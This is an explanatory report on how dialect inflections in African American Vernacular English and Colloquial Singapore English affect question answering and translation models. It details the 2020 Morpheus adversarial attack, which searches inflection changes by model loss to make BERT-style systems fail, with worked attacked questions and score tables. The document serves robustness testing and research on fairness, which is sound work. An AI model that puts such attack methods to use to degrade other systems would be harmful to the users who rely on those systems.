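# Non-standard English inflections in question answering and machine translation: African American Vernacular English and Colloquial Singapore English

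## How African American Vernacular English and Colloquial Singapore English mark tense, agreement and number

African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Colloquial Singapore English (CSE, also known as Singlish) have their own grammars, which mark tense, agreement and number differently from Standard English, the English that schools teach and publishers print. More than 30 million working-class African Americans speak urban forms of AAVE, according to *Urban African American Vernacular English*, an entry in the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English (eWAVE). CSE is the informal English of Singapore and has close to 4 million speakers, mainly of Chinese, Malay and Indian background, according to eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)*. Computer systems that answer questions or translate text learn mostly from Standard English, and since 2020 researchers have been measuring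 how much worse those systems do when the input departs from it.

The Standard English question "Who saw the accident yesterday?" can be "Who seen the accident yesterday?" in AAVE and "Who see the accident yesterday?" in CSE. Both versions are constructed, modelled on sentences that linguists have published, "They seen it" for AAVE and "Oh, I see him last week" for CSE. Only the form of the verb changes. If the question is about a local news story, a question answering system trained on few examples of these forms may return the wrong person or reply that the story contains no answer. A translation system may turn the past event into a present one. Users get no warning of these errors, and retyping the question in Standard English leaves them to work around the system's failure.

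*It's Morphin' Time!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020) describes itself as the first study of how altered inflections affect language systems. It distinguishes failing to understand a speaker from misinterpreting one, and its example of misinterpretation is a man whom police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". He had written in Arabic, so the case shows the harm a bad translation can do but is not evidence about English dialects.

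### Terms and scores

An inflection is a change in a word's form that marks grammar, such as tense (walk, walked), agreement (I want, she wants) or number (cat, cats). English words usually have fewer than five forms. Linguists define a dialect as a set of features that tend to occur together in the speech of some group. The term implies no judgement of status, and Standard English is a dialect too. "World Englishes" are the varieties of English spoken around the world, including native dialects and the settled second-language varieties of countries such as India and Pakistan.

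In most of the early experiments, a question answering system receives a question and a passage and must pick out the part that answers the question. Machine translation converts text from one language to another.

Researchers usually score question answering with F1, which measures how many words the system's answer shares with a reference answer. Say the reference is "two bus drivers" and the system returns "bus drivers". Both returned words are right, so precision is 2/2, or 1. The system found two of the three reference words, so recall is 2/3. F1 combines the two:

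F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

That is 80 out of 100 on the usual scale. If the system had returned "bus driver", only "bus" would match, so precision would be 1/2, recall 1/3, and the score 40. The measure is itself sensitive to inflection because it treats "driver" and "drivers" as different words. Naming the wrong person altogether scores 0, and the score for a whole test is the average over its questions. Under a stricter measure, exact match, an answer counts as correct only when the two answers are identical. Exact match was usually 3 to 9 points lower than F1 in the experiments of Tan and colleagues.

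BLEU does a similar job for translation. A program takes the system's output and works out what share of its single words, word pairs, three-word sequences and four-word sequences also occur in a human translator's version. With those shares as p₁ to p₄,

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference. A good translation that happens to use other words than the reference loses points. A BLEU score of 40 therefore does not mean that 40% of the sentences are right, and the useful comparison is between two scores for the same system on the same test sentences.

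A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. Engineers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task. BERT, the model in many of the early tests, learned by guessing words that its developers had masked. What such a model learns about English depends on its training text, and Ziems, Held and colleagues (2022) note in *Multi-VALUE* that the content filters developers apply to this text can exclude dialects other than standard American and British English.

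Before a language model processes text, a subword tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, commonly of 30,000 to 40,000 entries. Frequent words get their own entries, and rarer ones are split into fragments. The tokeniser uses only frequency statistics, not grammar. In *Mind Your Inflections!* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), one common tokeniser with a vocabulary of 20,000 cut "climbs" into "clim" and "bs", and "tumbled" into "t" and "umbled". "Take" and "took" are likely to share no pieces, so the model has to learn from its training text that they are forms of one verb. If that text nearly always puts "took" next to "yesterday", the model has very few examples of "take" in the same place to learn from.

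### African American Vernacular English

Standard English adds -s to a present-tense verb after "he", "she", "it" or a singular noun. AAVE speakers often leave it off, as in "Bruce like cheese", a sentence Lisa Green constructed as a native-speaker linguist for *Example 14-2* of the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures. "Was" can go with plural subjects, as in "The folks was there". The past participle, which Standard English uses after "have", can serve as the simple past, as in "They seen it". A verb can also describe a past event with no visible past marking, as in "They run there yesterday", though this sentence fits the previous pattern too, since "run" is both the base form and the participle. Tan and colleagues took the last three examples from a 2004 grammar of urban AAVE by the linguist Walt Wolfram.

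The Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), which Tyler Kendall and Charlie Farrington released in 2018, consists of transcribed interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005. The version that Tan and colleagues prepared for *Mind Your Inflections!* contains about 1.14 million words spoken by the interviewees. One interviewee says "I dreamed about we was over my uh, father mother house". This sentence has two possessives without -s (the house belongs to the father's mother) and "was" after "we", but "dreamed" has its usual past ending. Another interviewee speaks of a boy who would "pretend like he don't do nothing". Using "don't" for "doesn't" is a difference in agreement, while the double negative is a separate feature of the dialect that involves no inflection.

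AAVE is closest to Standard English in how it marks number. Plural -s can be absent, but Green, in *African American English/Occurrence of nominal plural markers*, gives "two dogs" as the regular form and marks her confidence as certain. Test text that drops the -s from every plural noun would be a poor imitation of the dialect.

AAVE speakers can also omit the copula, the form of "be" that links a subject to a description. *Introducing the Platform of the Electronic World Atlas of Varieties of English* (Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, 2025) gives the example "She smart" and argues that teachers should not treat it as a plain error. The omission follows rules, so a speaker who can say "She smart" still needs the verb after "I" and says "I'm finished", not "I finished". Children who grow up with AAVE learn this early, without being taught.

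Habitual "be" shows why replacing dialect forms with standard ones is risky. When a CORAAL interviewee says "I be over with my friends", the uninflected "be" means that this happens regularly. APiCS Online's *Position of tense, aspect, and mood markers in relation to the verb* quotes another example from Green's work, "he doesn't even be there", and translates it as "he is not even usually there". A program that "corrects" this to "he isn't even there" changes the meaning from a habit to a single moment. Similarly, a system that silently converts "Who be at the front desk?" (who normally works there) into "Who is at the front desk?" (who is there now) can return an accurate answer to the wrong question. Habitual "be" also combines with other markers. In "we be done read it in the newspaper", "be" marks the habit and "done" marks the reading as complete, and no single Standard English inflection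 expresses both.

### Colloquial Singapore English

CSE grew up in contact with Chinese languages and Malay, whose verbs do not change form for tense. Its speakers can leave a verb unmarked when the rest of the sentence gives the time. Tan and Mycock's *Acceptability judgements in Colloquial Singaporean English* includes the example "Yesterday, she go to the store", where "yesterday" gives the past time that Standard English would also mark with "went". Third-person -s is likewise optional, as in "He want to see how we talk" or "It look very cheap". However, CSE does not use participles as past tense forms. The linguists Lisa Lim and Umberto Ansaldo rated that feature as absent in eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Levelling of past tense/past participle verb forms*. "Who seen the accident?" is therefore a plausible question in AAVE but an unlikely one in CSE.

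Where Standard English would use a verb form, CSE often uses a separate word to mark aspect, meaning how an event unfolds (whether it is complete or has just begun, for example). The most common is "already", and "finish" can also mark completion. Lim and Ansaldo's *Singlish/Suppletion according to tense and aspect* compares "We eat already", meaning "we have already eaten", with the plain statement "We eat durian", which uses the same verb form. According to their *Singlish/Aspect markers and inchoative meaning*, "The tongue red already" means that the tongue has turned red, not that it was red, so "already" is not simply a past tense marker. With a negative, it means "any more", as in "I don't drink coffee already". It can also accompany an ordinary past tense, as in "I forgot already", from a speaker in the Singapore part of the International Corpus of English. Another word, "lastime",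 works both as an adverb and as a past tense marker, according to APiCS Online's *Singlish/Tightness of the link between the past marker and the verb*.

Plural -s is also optional, as is the copula, which is missing from "Today Saturday", "Tom very tall" and "Sally at home". CSE writing also contains inflections that Standard English would not allow. On a Singaporean computer forum, Tan and colleagues found both "How do time machine works??", which has an extra -s, and "I have try it already", which lacks an -ed. A test that only removes endings misses the ones that CSE writers add.

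### How often speakers use the forms

Speakers use most of these features only some of the time. A speaker can mark one verb for tense and leave the next bare, as in "We went in, take half an hour to come out", which Tan and Mycock quote from earlier research on CSE. Linguists therefore count how often speakers use a marking where Standard English requires it.

The most detailed recent count for Singapore is in *Sociolinguistic Factors Affecting Tense Variation in Singapore English* (Leong, 2021). Leong interviewed 30 Singaporeans about their work and childhood and counted verbs in past contexts, leaving out "be" and verbs such as "cut" that have the same present and past forms.

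| Type of past-tense verb | Verbs counted | Marked for past | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (walk, walked) | 403 | 243 | 60.3% |
| Irregular (go, went) | 423 | 363 | 85.8% |
| All | 826 | 606 | 73.4% |

An earlier count by the linguist Ulrike Gut, which did include "be", came to 78.4%. In a written questionnaire, Leong's participants marked about 94.5% of past verbs, against an average of 70.5% in their own speech. Leong concludes that pronunciation explains most of the missing endings. Singaporeans tend to drop a final t or d from many kinds of words, so "walked" loses its past marking but "went" does not. One participant produced four past-tense contexts in speech and marked none, and he omitted past marking in writing too. His scores were so far from the rest that Leong excluded him from the main analysis. For a speaker like him, the ending may be optional in the grammar.

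These data probably show more marking than ordinary CSE conversation would, because Leong asked participants to use Standard Singapore English throughout. Some may well have relaxed into CSE, though, since the interviews took place in settings such as cafés. The sample was also small and came through Leong's own social network. The gap between speech and writing still matters for systems that take typed input, because transcripts of speech will contain many more bare verbs than what the same people write in a careful setting. A formal questionnaire cannot show how often people mark the past in casual typing, on forums or in chat.

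Tan and Mycock studied the same features by asking 80 native CSE speakers aged 18 to 25 to rate written sentences from 1 to 5 for how natural they would sound in relaxed conversation. Sentences with past marking averaged 4.24 and those without it 3.40. For the copula, the averages were 4.33 with and 3.17 without. These speakers accept the bare forms but on the whole prefer the marked ones, even when judging informal talk. The kind of verb made no significant difference to the ratings, which fits Leong's explanation, since someone reading "walk" is not dropping a final consonant. The ratings measure what people accept, not how often they use each form. Comparable counts for CSE plurals are hard to find.

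In Wolfram's classic survey of Black speakers in Detroit, published in 1969, lower-working-class speakers left out third-person singular -s about 71% of the time, and upper-middle-class speakers about 1% of the time. The figures are old and come from a single city, but a gap this wide makes it hard to give a single AAVE rate for any feature. A test set in which every third-person singular verb lacks -s would overstate how often even the group that drops it most does so.

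### Inflection and the features that travel with it

"They seen it" differs from Standard English in one inflection. Many dialect sentences differ in several ways at once, so a system may fail on them for reasons unrelated to inflection.

| Example | Variety | What differs from Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| He want to see how we talk | CSE | inflection (no -s) |
| father mother house | AAVE | inflection (no possessive -s) |
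| Tom very tall | CSE | copula (no "is") |
| I be over with my friends | AAVE | auxiliary ("be" for habit) |
| We eat already | CSE | inflection and vocabulary ("already" for completion) |
| They sold already ah? | CSE | auxiliary (no "have"), word order, vocabulary ("ah") |
| John never eat durian | CSE | negation and inflection |

The last sentence is the easiest to misread. It means that John did not eat the durian on some past occasion, according to eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Never as preverbal past tense negator*. A Standard English reader or a translation system could take it to mean that John avoids durian altogether. Adding -s to "eat" would make that misreading more likely. CSE also has sentence-final particles such as "lah", "lor" and "hor", which signal a speaker's attitude and have no Standard English equivalent.

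Grammatical categories do not always separate inflections from other features. Ziems and colleagues follow eWAVE's scheme in sorting their dialect rules into 12 groups. Their "agreement" group includes "He speak English", which changes an inflection, the omission of "be", which removes a whole word, and "It's some food in the fridge", where "it" replaces "there". Any of these could cause a loss of accuracy on sentences with agreement features. Morpheus, the program behind the 2020 experiments, changes only inflections, whereas Multi-VALUE, the rule system of Ziems and colleagues, also moves, adds and deletes words, so the two sets of results do not measure the same thing.

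### Native dialects and learners' forms

People learning English as a second language also leave off endings, so a learner's "she go" looks the same as a dialect speaker's. Tan and colleagues treat the two groups together in *It's Morphin' Time!*, partly because about two-thirds of the world's English speakers, more than 700 million people, learned it as a second language.

The forms have different origins, though. AAVE speakers acquire their grammar in childhood from the people around them, and that grammar allows the bare verb in "Bruce like cheese". Learners are usually aiming at Standard English, and their omissions vary with their first language and proficiency. A missing -s is not a reliable sign of language contact. People in the east of England say "He like it" too, and the linguist Peter Trudgill gave the form the highest frequency rating in eWAVE's *East Anglian English/Invariant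 present tense forms due to zero marking*.

CSE is harder to classify as a native or second-language variety. English spread in Singapore through contact and schooling, and in a 2015 government survey 36.9% of residents named it as their main language at home. Singaporeans increasingly regard themselves as native speakers, according to the atlas's entry. In their *Introduction* to eWAVE, Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret list both CSE and AAVE with the high-contact native varieties, and put Indian and Pakistani English under a separate heading for second-language varieties. Leong found no significant effect of first language on past marking, but most of the older participants had grown up without English at home and most of the English-speaking ones were young, so the effects of age and first language are difficult to separate.

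The distinction between learners' errors and dialect grammar affects both what a test can show and how to repair a system. A judge's opinion that a learner could have written an altered sentence is not evidence that an AAVE speaker would write it. Similarly, training a model on learners' errors does not teach it about habitual "be".

### What eWAVE records

eWAVE is the usual source for researchers who want to know which features belong to which variety. Version 3.0 covers 77 varieties, of which 26 are English-based pidgins and creoles, and Kortmann, Lunkenheimer and Ehret, in *eWAVE 3.0*, credit 84 contributors, who drew on published descriptions, corpora and native speakers' knowledge. The atlas concerns spontaneous speech. Urban, rural and earlier AAVE have separate entries.

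For each variety a specialist worked through the same questionnaire of 235 grammatical features in 12 areas. Pronouns have the most, with 47. Tense and aspect have 33, verb morphology has 26 and agreement 15. Every feature receives one of these ratings:

- A: pervasive or obligatory
- B: neither pervasive nor extremely rare
- C: exists, but extremely rare
- D: known to be absent
- X or ?: not applicable, or no information

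eWAVE summarizes the ratings in two statistics. Attestation is the percentage of varieties in which a feature occurs at all. Pervasiveness estimates how common the feature is in those varieties, counting an A as 1, a B as 0.6 and a C as 0.3. The missing third-person -s, which many schoolteachers would mark as a mistake, is listed as *Invariant present tense forms due to zero marking*. It has an A in 26 of the atlas's 77 varieties, a B in 14 and a C in 13, so its attestation is 53/77, or 69%. Its pervasiveness is (26 + 0.6 × 14 + 0.3 × 13) / 53, or 72%.

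eWAVE's editors acknowledge that most ratings reflect one specialist's judgement, that contributors did not all draw the line between A and B in the same place, and that their weights are "certainly only one of many" possible choices. An A also covers both "obligatory" and "pervasive" features, a distinction that matters for generating realistic text. eWAVE's *Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Zero past tense forms of regular verbs* shows that Lim and Ansaldo gave an A to unmarked regular past verbs in CSE, but Leong's participants, who were speaking more carefully than usual, marked 60% of theirs. Ziems and colleagues treat the editors' weights as probabilities, so Multi-VALUE applies an A-rated rule every time it can. A rule based on this rating would leave every regular past verb unmarked, which CSE speakers do not do.

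## Question answering with altered inflections: BERT and SpanBERT on SQuAD, 2020

In July 2020, Tan and colleagues presented the first experiment to measure how altered inflections affect question answering, at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. BERT and its relatives were then the usual models for the task. The researchers took questions in Standard English, used Morpheus to change the inflections until a given model failed, and compared the model's F1 before and after. All the models they tested are now obsolete, so the scores are a poor guide to how a current assistant would perform. The method is still available in TextAttack, an open-source toolkit for attacking language models, which includes a word swap based on it.

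### How Morpheus alters a question

An adversarial attack is a search for small changes to an input that make a particular model go wrong. Morpheus is an attack that may change nothing except inflections. To steer the search it uses the model's loss, the number that training pushes down. In this kind of question answering the loss is, roughly, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose a change of inflection lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.5. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69, but the model still returns the correct answer and F1 stays at 100. F1 would give the search nothing to follow until the answer flipped, and Tan and colleagues advise against steering by it. Written out, Morpheus looks for

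x′ = argmax L(y, f(x_c)), taken over the altered versions x_c

where x_c is the question x with some of its inflections changed, f(x_c) is the model's prediction for that version, y is the correct answer and L is the loss.

A question with five changeable words and four forms of each has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. Morpheus avoids trying them all by settling one word at a time:

1. Split the question into words and tag each word's part of speech.
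2. Go to the first noun, verb or adjective, reduce it to its base form and list its inflected forms. Keep only forms of the same part of speech. In "There's a jumping duck", "duck" is a noun, so "ducks" is a candidate and "ducked" is not.
3. Put each candidate into the question, run the model and note the loss.
4. Keep the form that raises the loss most. If none raises it, leave the word alone.
5. Move on to the next noun, verb or adjective, with the earlier changes still in place.
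6. Stop as soon as the model's answer scores 0. If the question runs out first, go through it again from the last word to the first.

For the five-word question this takes about 20 runs of the model per pass. The shortcut can miss the most damaging combination because the best choice for one word may depend on a later one. The reversed pass is meant to catch some of these cases. The search also does more damage when it carries earlier changes forward. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, fell from 88.52 to 69.47 under the step-by-step search, but only to 74.38 when Morpheus chose each word's form separately and combined the choices afterwards. Lifting the part-of-speech rule lowered the models' scores by about another 10% of the original. Tan and colleagues attributed that extra loss to changes in the questions' meaning.

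One published example starts from "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?", which the model answered with "2018". Morpheus goes through the words it can inflect from left to right. It changes "is" to "are" but leaves "suspended" and "team" unchanged, which means no other form of either word raised the loss when the search reached it. For "scheduled", the options include "schedule", "schedules" and "scheduling", and Morpheus picks "schedule" because it raises the loss the most. It then changes "return" to "returned". The question is now "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", and the model predicts that the passage contains no answer. An empty answer shares no words with "2018", so F1 is 0 and the search ends.

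### The test on SQuAD

The questions came from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which contains more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles. In version 1.1, every question has an answer in its passage, so a model trained on it must always return some words from the passage. Version 2.0 adds about 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote to look like the answerable ones, and a model trained on it may decline to answer. Tan and colleagues used the development set because the official test questions are not public, and they scored both kinds of model on the same answerable questions.

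Besides BERT and SpanBERT, the tests included two older systems, both versions of a network called BiDAF. One used GloVe word vectors, which are the same wherever a word occurs, and the other used ELMo vectors, which depend on the rest of the sentence. Unlike BERT, SpanBERT was pretrained to predict whole runs of masked words.

As a baseline, Tan and colleagues also gave every noun, verb and adjective a randomly chosen inflection, without consulting the model. Because the models started from different scores, they reported the relative decrease:

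relative decrease = (original F1 − altered F1) / original F1

For BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 and attacked by Morpheus, that is (81.19 − 57.47) / 81.19, or 29.2%. These are the scores on answerable questions, with relative decreases in brackets:

| Model | Trained on | Original | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with GloVe | SQuAD 1.1 | 78.67 | 74.00 (5.9%) | 53.94 (31.4%) |
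| BiDAF with ELMo | SQuAD 1.1 | 80.90 | 76.81 (5.1%) | 62.17 (23.2%) |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.14 | 90.90 (2.4%) | 82.79 (11.1%) |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.88 | 91.61 (0.3%) | 82.86 (9.8%) |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.19 | 74.13 (8.7%) | 57.47 (29.2%) |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 88.52 | 84.88 (4.1%) | 69.47 (21.5%) |

Two things seem to reduce a model's losses when inflections are altered. The first is pretraining on text in context, which Tan and colleagues think exposes a model to more of the settings in which each inflection occurs. BiDAF lost less with ELMo than with GloVe, and BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 lost about a third as much as BiDAF with GloVe. The second is having to answer every question. BERT and SpanBERT each lost more than twice as large a share of their score after training on SQuAD 2.0, which lets a model decline to answer, as after training on SQuAD 1.1. The option to decline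 cannot be the only cause of the losses, though, since BiDAF with GloVe lacked it and lost the largest share of all.

The size of the drop also depends on the particular model. Later in 2020, Tan and colleagues ran Morpheus against another BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0, the "base" version with 110 million parameters. Its F1 on answerable questions fell from 74.58 to 61.37, a relative decrease of about 18%, compared with 29% for the earlier BERT. Neither figure represents the effect of non-standard inflections on BERT in general.

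### Why models that can decline lose more

Even in Standard English, BERT scored 12 points lower on answerable questions after training on SQuAD 2.0 than after training on SQuAD 1.1, because a model that can decline to answer will sometimes do so when the answer is there. Tan and colleagues argue that altered inflections make this worse by biasing the models towards "no answer", and that the bias is stronger in BERT than in SpanBERT.

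They did not publish a count of refusals, but their scores on the full development set allow a rough check. About half of the set's 11,873 questions have no answer. With random inflections, BERT's F1 on the full set fell from 81.52 to 78.87, much less than on the answerable questions. If both scores come from the same altered questions, BERT's score on the unanswerable ones must have risen from about 82 to about 84. More frequent refusals would explain both this rise and the fall on answerable questions. By the same arithmetic, SpanBERT's score on the unanswerable questions would have fallen by about one point, which fits the claim that its bias is weaker.

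The bias towards "no answer" is weaker in the base version of BERT than in some other models trained on SQuAD 2.0. Under Morpheus, BERT's F1 fell by about 13 points on both the answerable questions and the full set, so the attack must have hurt it about as much on questions without an answer, by pushing it to answer when it should have declined. Models also failed on answerable questions by giving wrong answers instead of refusing. In another published example, the altered question changed the answer from "Rollo" to "almost no foreign settlers".

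Tan and colleagues suggest one possible explanation for why the option to decline makes a model more fragile, but they left testing it to future work. They picture all possible inputs as a space that the model divides among its answers. In a model trained on SQuAD 1.1, each answer's region borders the next, so a slightly altered question has room to move without changing its answer. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 must also fit in "no answer", which shrinks the other regions and may fill the gaps between them. An altered question is then more likely to land in "no answer".

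Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) provided indirect evidence from a different attack in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*. They trained BERT, SpanBERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD 1.1 and, separately, on SQuAD 2.0. They left the questions unchanged and added to each passage a misleading sentence that shared many words with the question. The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 15% to 21% of the answerable questions, and to a wrong answer on 8% to 11%. The models trained on SQuAD 1.1 switched to a wrong answer on 25% to 29%.

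Tran and colleagues then ran the test again without the option to decline. SpanBERT's score fell from 91.3 to 75.8 when trained on SQuAD 2.0, and from 91.5 to 68.6 when trained on SQuAD 1.1. BERT and RoBERTa also did better when trained on SQuAD 2.0. So the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 were often still ranking the correct answer above the other candidates in the passage, but ranking "unanswerable" higher still. This supports the part of the conjecture in which "no answer" takes over the space around a correct answer. However, the test used misleading sentences rather than altered inflections, so the direct check would be to force the same models to answer the Morpheus questions.

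A refusal and a wrong answer both get an F1 score of 0, but they affect the user differently. Tan and colleagues' summary for Salesforce, where some of them worked, describes users who are repeatedly told that the system didn't understand the question. A refusal at least shows the user that something went wrong. But in SQuAD 2.0, a refusal means specifically that the passage has no answer, and a user who believes this will stop looking.

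Current systems may fail differently. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5.6-terra answer 400 questions from people's email archives. It answered 92.8% correctly in the original wording. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points, which was not statistically significant, when another model made the wording ungrammatical by shuffling word order and adding errors in tense, agreement and number. It fell by 2.6 points, which was significant, when rules converted the questions to CSE. Among wrong answers where the system had found the right email, the errors caused by rewording were distinguished by misreading the request rather than declining to answer. The refusals of 2020 may have been largely a by-product of training on SQuAD 2.0.

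### Altered questions transfer only in part

Morpheus tailors each question to one model. To find out how much of the drop in scores depends on this tailoring, Tan and colleagues tested models on questions altered for a different model. The table gives the F1 scores on answerable questions for the two models trained on SQuAD 2.0.

| Questions | BERT | SpanBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.19 | 88.52 |
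| Random inflections | 74.13 | 84.88 |
| Altered for BiDAF with GloVe | 72.21 | 81.95 |
| Altered for BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 69.68 | 80.11 |
| Altered for SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 | 70.05 | 77.89 |
| Altered for the model itself | 57.47 | 69.47 |

Questions altered to attack a different model lowered scores by between about a third and a little over half as much as a direct attack. They lowered BERT's scores by only 2 to 4 points more than random inflections did. Much of the fall to 57.47 therefore comes from weaknesses peculiar to the model under attack, which Morpheus found by querying it repeatedly. The transferred scores are more relevant than the direct ones to real speakers, who do not choose their inflections by querying a model, though the transferred questions also come from a search for failures.

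The altered questions also transferred less well to models that cannot decline to answer. Questions altered for BiDAF with GloVe lowered BERT's score by 9 points when it was trained on SQuAD 2.0 and by 3.5 points when it was trained on SQuAD 1.1. Tan and colleagues suggest that each model divides the space of answers slightly differently, so the same small change has different effects, but they did not test this conjecture either.

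### Altered sentences are not dialect

Tan and colleagues concluded from the SQuAD results that such models would discriminate against second-language speakers if companies deployed them unchanged, and their abstract lists AAVE and CSE speakers among those at risk. The results show that a model can lose a correct answer when only inflections change. They don't show how often this would happen to any group of speakers, because Morpheus has no information about how any group would write. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that Morpheus finds the errors that hurt the model, which are not necessarily those real second-language speakers make. It also produced some unrealistic sentences. Crowdworkers judged that a person could have written most of a sample, but nobody asked them whether an AAVE or CSE speaker would.

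Three of the four Morpheus researchers later co-wrote *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2021), which distinguishes average-case from worst-case tests. An average-case test estimates expected performance under some kind of variation, while a worst-case test looks for the lower bound. That lower bound is valid, and can support a claim about users, only if the test draws its changes from a distribution that models the variation in question. Morpheus draws on every inflected form of the right part of speech, so its scores are at best a lower bound for English with arbitrary inflections. Even that bound isn't guaranteed, because Morpheus chooses inflections one word at a time and can miss the worst case.

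The two question answering examples in the 2020 paper make the difference concrete. The second began as "Who upon arriving gave the original viking settlers a common identity?" and became "Who upon arrive give the original viking settler a common identities?" Together they contain seven changes, which can be set beside forms that speakers of the dialects have used:

| Change by Morpheus | Closest attested form | Match |
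|---|---|---|
| is → are, with "team" | AAVE: The folks was there | no, the levelling runs the other way |
| scheduled → schedule | CSE: I have try it already | yes |
| to return → to returned | CSE: I want to shopping only | partial, -ing and not -ed |
| upon arriving → upon arrive | none found | no |
| gave → give | CSE: I see him last week | yes |
| settlers → settler | AAVE: two boy | yes |
| identity → identities, after "a" | none found | no |

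All three clear matches remove a marking that Standard English requires, but they match in form, not frequency. APiCS's *Value No nominal plural word* records both "four books" and "two boy" for African American English, and the form with the ending is more common. Plurals without -s are more common in CSE, and according to eWAVE's *Datapoint Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Absence of plural marking only after quantifiers*, they are not limited to positions after words such as "two" or "many". By contrast, "to returned" and "a common identities" add endings, and "the team are" is standard in British English.

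Plural nouns and -ing forms are uncommon in the original SQuAD questions, and they are among the categories whose share Morpheus changed most. Tan and colleagues suspect that Morpheus succeeds by finding contexts in which the training data rarely has these forms, which would explain why its search favours odd additions. Forms that are rare in questions about Wikipedia are not necessarily grammatical in AAVE or CSE, so the overlap between the two is partly due to chance.

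The altered questions also have more non-standard inflections per word than most dialect sentences. Morpheus changed three of the eight words in the question about the suspended team. The CSE sentence "But after a while it become quite senseless to me", from eWAVE's *Datapoint Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Invariant present tense forms due to zero marking*, has one non-standard inflection in ten words. Rules based on a dialect's grammar also apply less often. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) includes a rule that turns "She studies linguistics" into the AAVE form "She study linguistics". The rule changed only 17% of the items in QNLI, a dataset built from SQuAD questions, whereas nearly every question contains a noun, verb or adjective that Morpheus can alter.

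Ziems and colleagues class Morpheus as an adversarial attack and distinguish dialects from such attacks because dialects vary systematically. They also checked their rules by having three AAVE speakers from Atlanta judge each sentence. For the inflection rule, a majority accepted 97.1% of 761 changes, and all three agreed on 82.3%. This doesn't show that AAVE speakers would use the bare verb every time, but the Morpheus questions have no evidence of this kind.

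Morpheus cannot produce some other dialect forms. It cannot delete words, so it could never produce "When the suspended team scheduled to return?", a constructed AAVE version of the question that omits the copula. It also chooses only from a dictionary of standard inflections, which does not list regularized forms such as "catched" for "caught". CSE speakers sometimes use such forms, and eWAVE's *Datapoint Colloquial Singapore English (Singlish)/Levelling of past tense/past participle verb forms* rates the feature as neither pervasive nor extremely rare.

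Tan and colleagues reason that changing a word's inflection preserves its general sense because the root stays the same. This holds for "schedule" and "scheduled", but Morpheus can also replace "is" with the habitual "be" of AAVE, which can turn a question into a different one, as in the front-desk example earlier. The reference answer might then be wrong, and a model that answered the new question correctly would score 0.

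### What random inflections can and cannot stand for

The random baseline is probably closer to ordinary use than Morpheus, since people don't choose verb forms to make a particular model fail. In the 2021 paper's terms, it is an average-case test. The losses are correspondingly smaller, from 0.3% for SpanBERT trained on SQuAD 1.1 to 8.7% for BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0. They are also harder to dismiss, because BERT lost 7 points to changes that were not chosen to make it fail.

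Like Morpheus, though, the random baseline follows no grammatical rules. It is as likely to add a plural after "a" as to drop one after "two", and it picks a form for every eligible word, while speakers of both dialects use many standard forms. This makes it harsher than real dialect. In other ways it is too mild, because it leaves out missing copulas, "already" as a marker of completion, double negatives and dialect vocabulary, any of which could also hurt a model's performance. These scores therefore don't show whether the true loss for AAVE or CSE speakers was above or below the baseline.

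A better average-case test would use each inflection as often as speakers do. In their Salesforce summary, Tan and colleagues suggest something similar for training, replacing the mix of inflections that defeats a model with the mix found in a particular dialect. A test built this way would need counts for each feature. The Singaporeans in the 2021 interviews described earlier left about 27% of their past-tense verbs unmarked, so a question with one past-tense verb would reach the model in its standard form nearly three times out of four. Suppose each unmarked verb harmed BERT as much as a whole question of random inflections, which is probably too pessimistic. The average loss on those questions would then be about 2 points of F1, rather than 7 or 24, and all of it would come from the roughly one in four questions with an unmarked verb.

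## English-French translation with altered inflections, 2020

Tan and colleagues also used Morpheus to test machine translation, where scores fell much further than in question answering. Transformer-big, the stronger of their two systems, lost about half of its BLEU score. Some of that loss came from bad translations, as the systems sometimes produced French about an unrelated subject or returned the English untranslated. But BLEU also falls when a system correctly translates an altered sentence, and the published scores do not separate the two kinds of loss.

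### Set-up and scores

The test used newstest2014, a set of 3,003 English news sentences with human translations into French. Both systems came from fairseq, an open-source toolkit. One was a convolutional model, whose layers each combine a few neighbouring words. The other, Transformer-big, was a transformer, which can relate each word directly to every other. BERT and today's large language models use the same design.

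On SQuAD, Morpheus chose inflections based on the model's loss. For translation, it kept the inflections that lowered BLEU most, so it needed only the translated text, which any online translation service supplies. Searching with chrF, which scores short sequences of characters instead of whole words, gave comparable results.

| Model | Original | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|
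| Convolutional model | 40.83 | 27.72 (32.1%) | 17.31 (57.6%) |
| Transformer-big | 43.16 | 30.41 (29.5%) | 20.57 (52.3%) |

The brackets show the relative decrease. For Transformer-big under Morpheus, the paper prints 56.25%, but the table uses 52.3%, recomputed from the paper's scores as (43.16 − 20.57) / 43.16. The printed figure appears to be an error, since a 56.25% drop would need a final score of 18.88, and the paper elsewhere correctly reports a run that ended at 20.85 as a drop of 51.69%.

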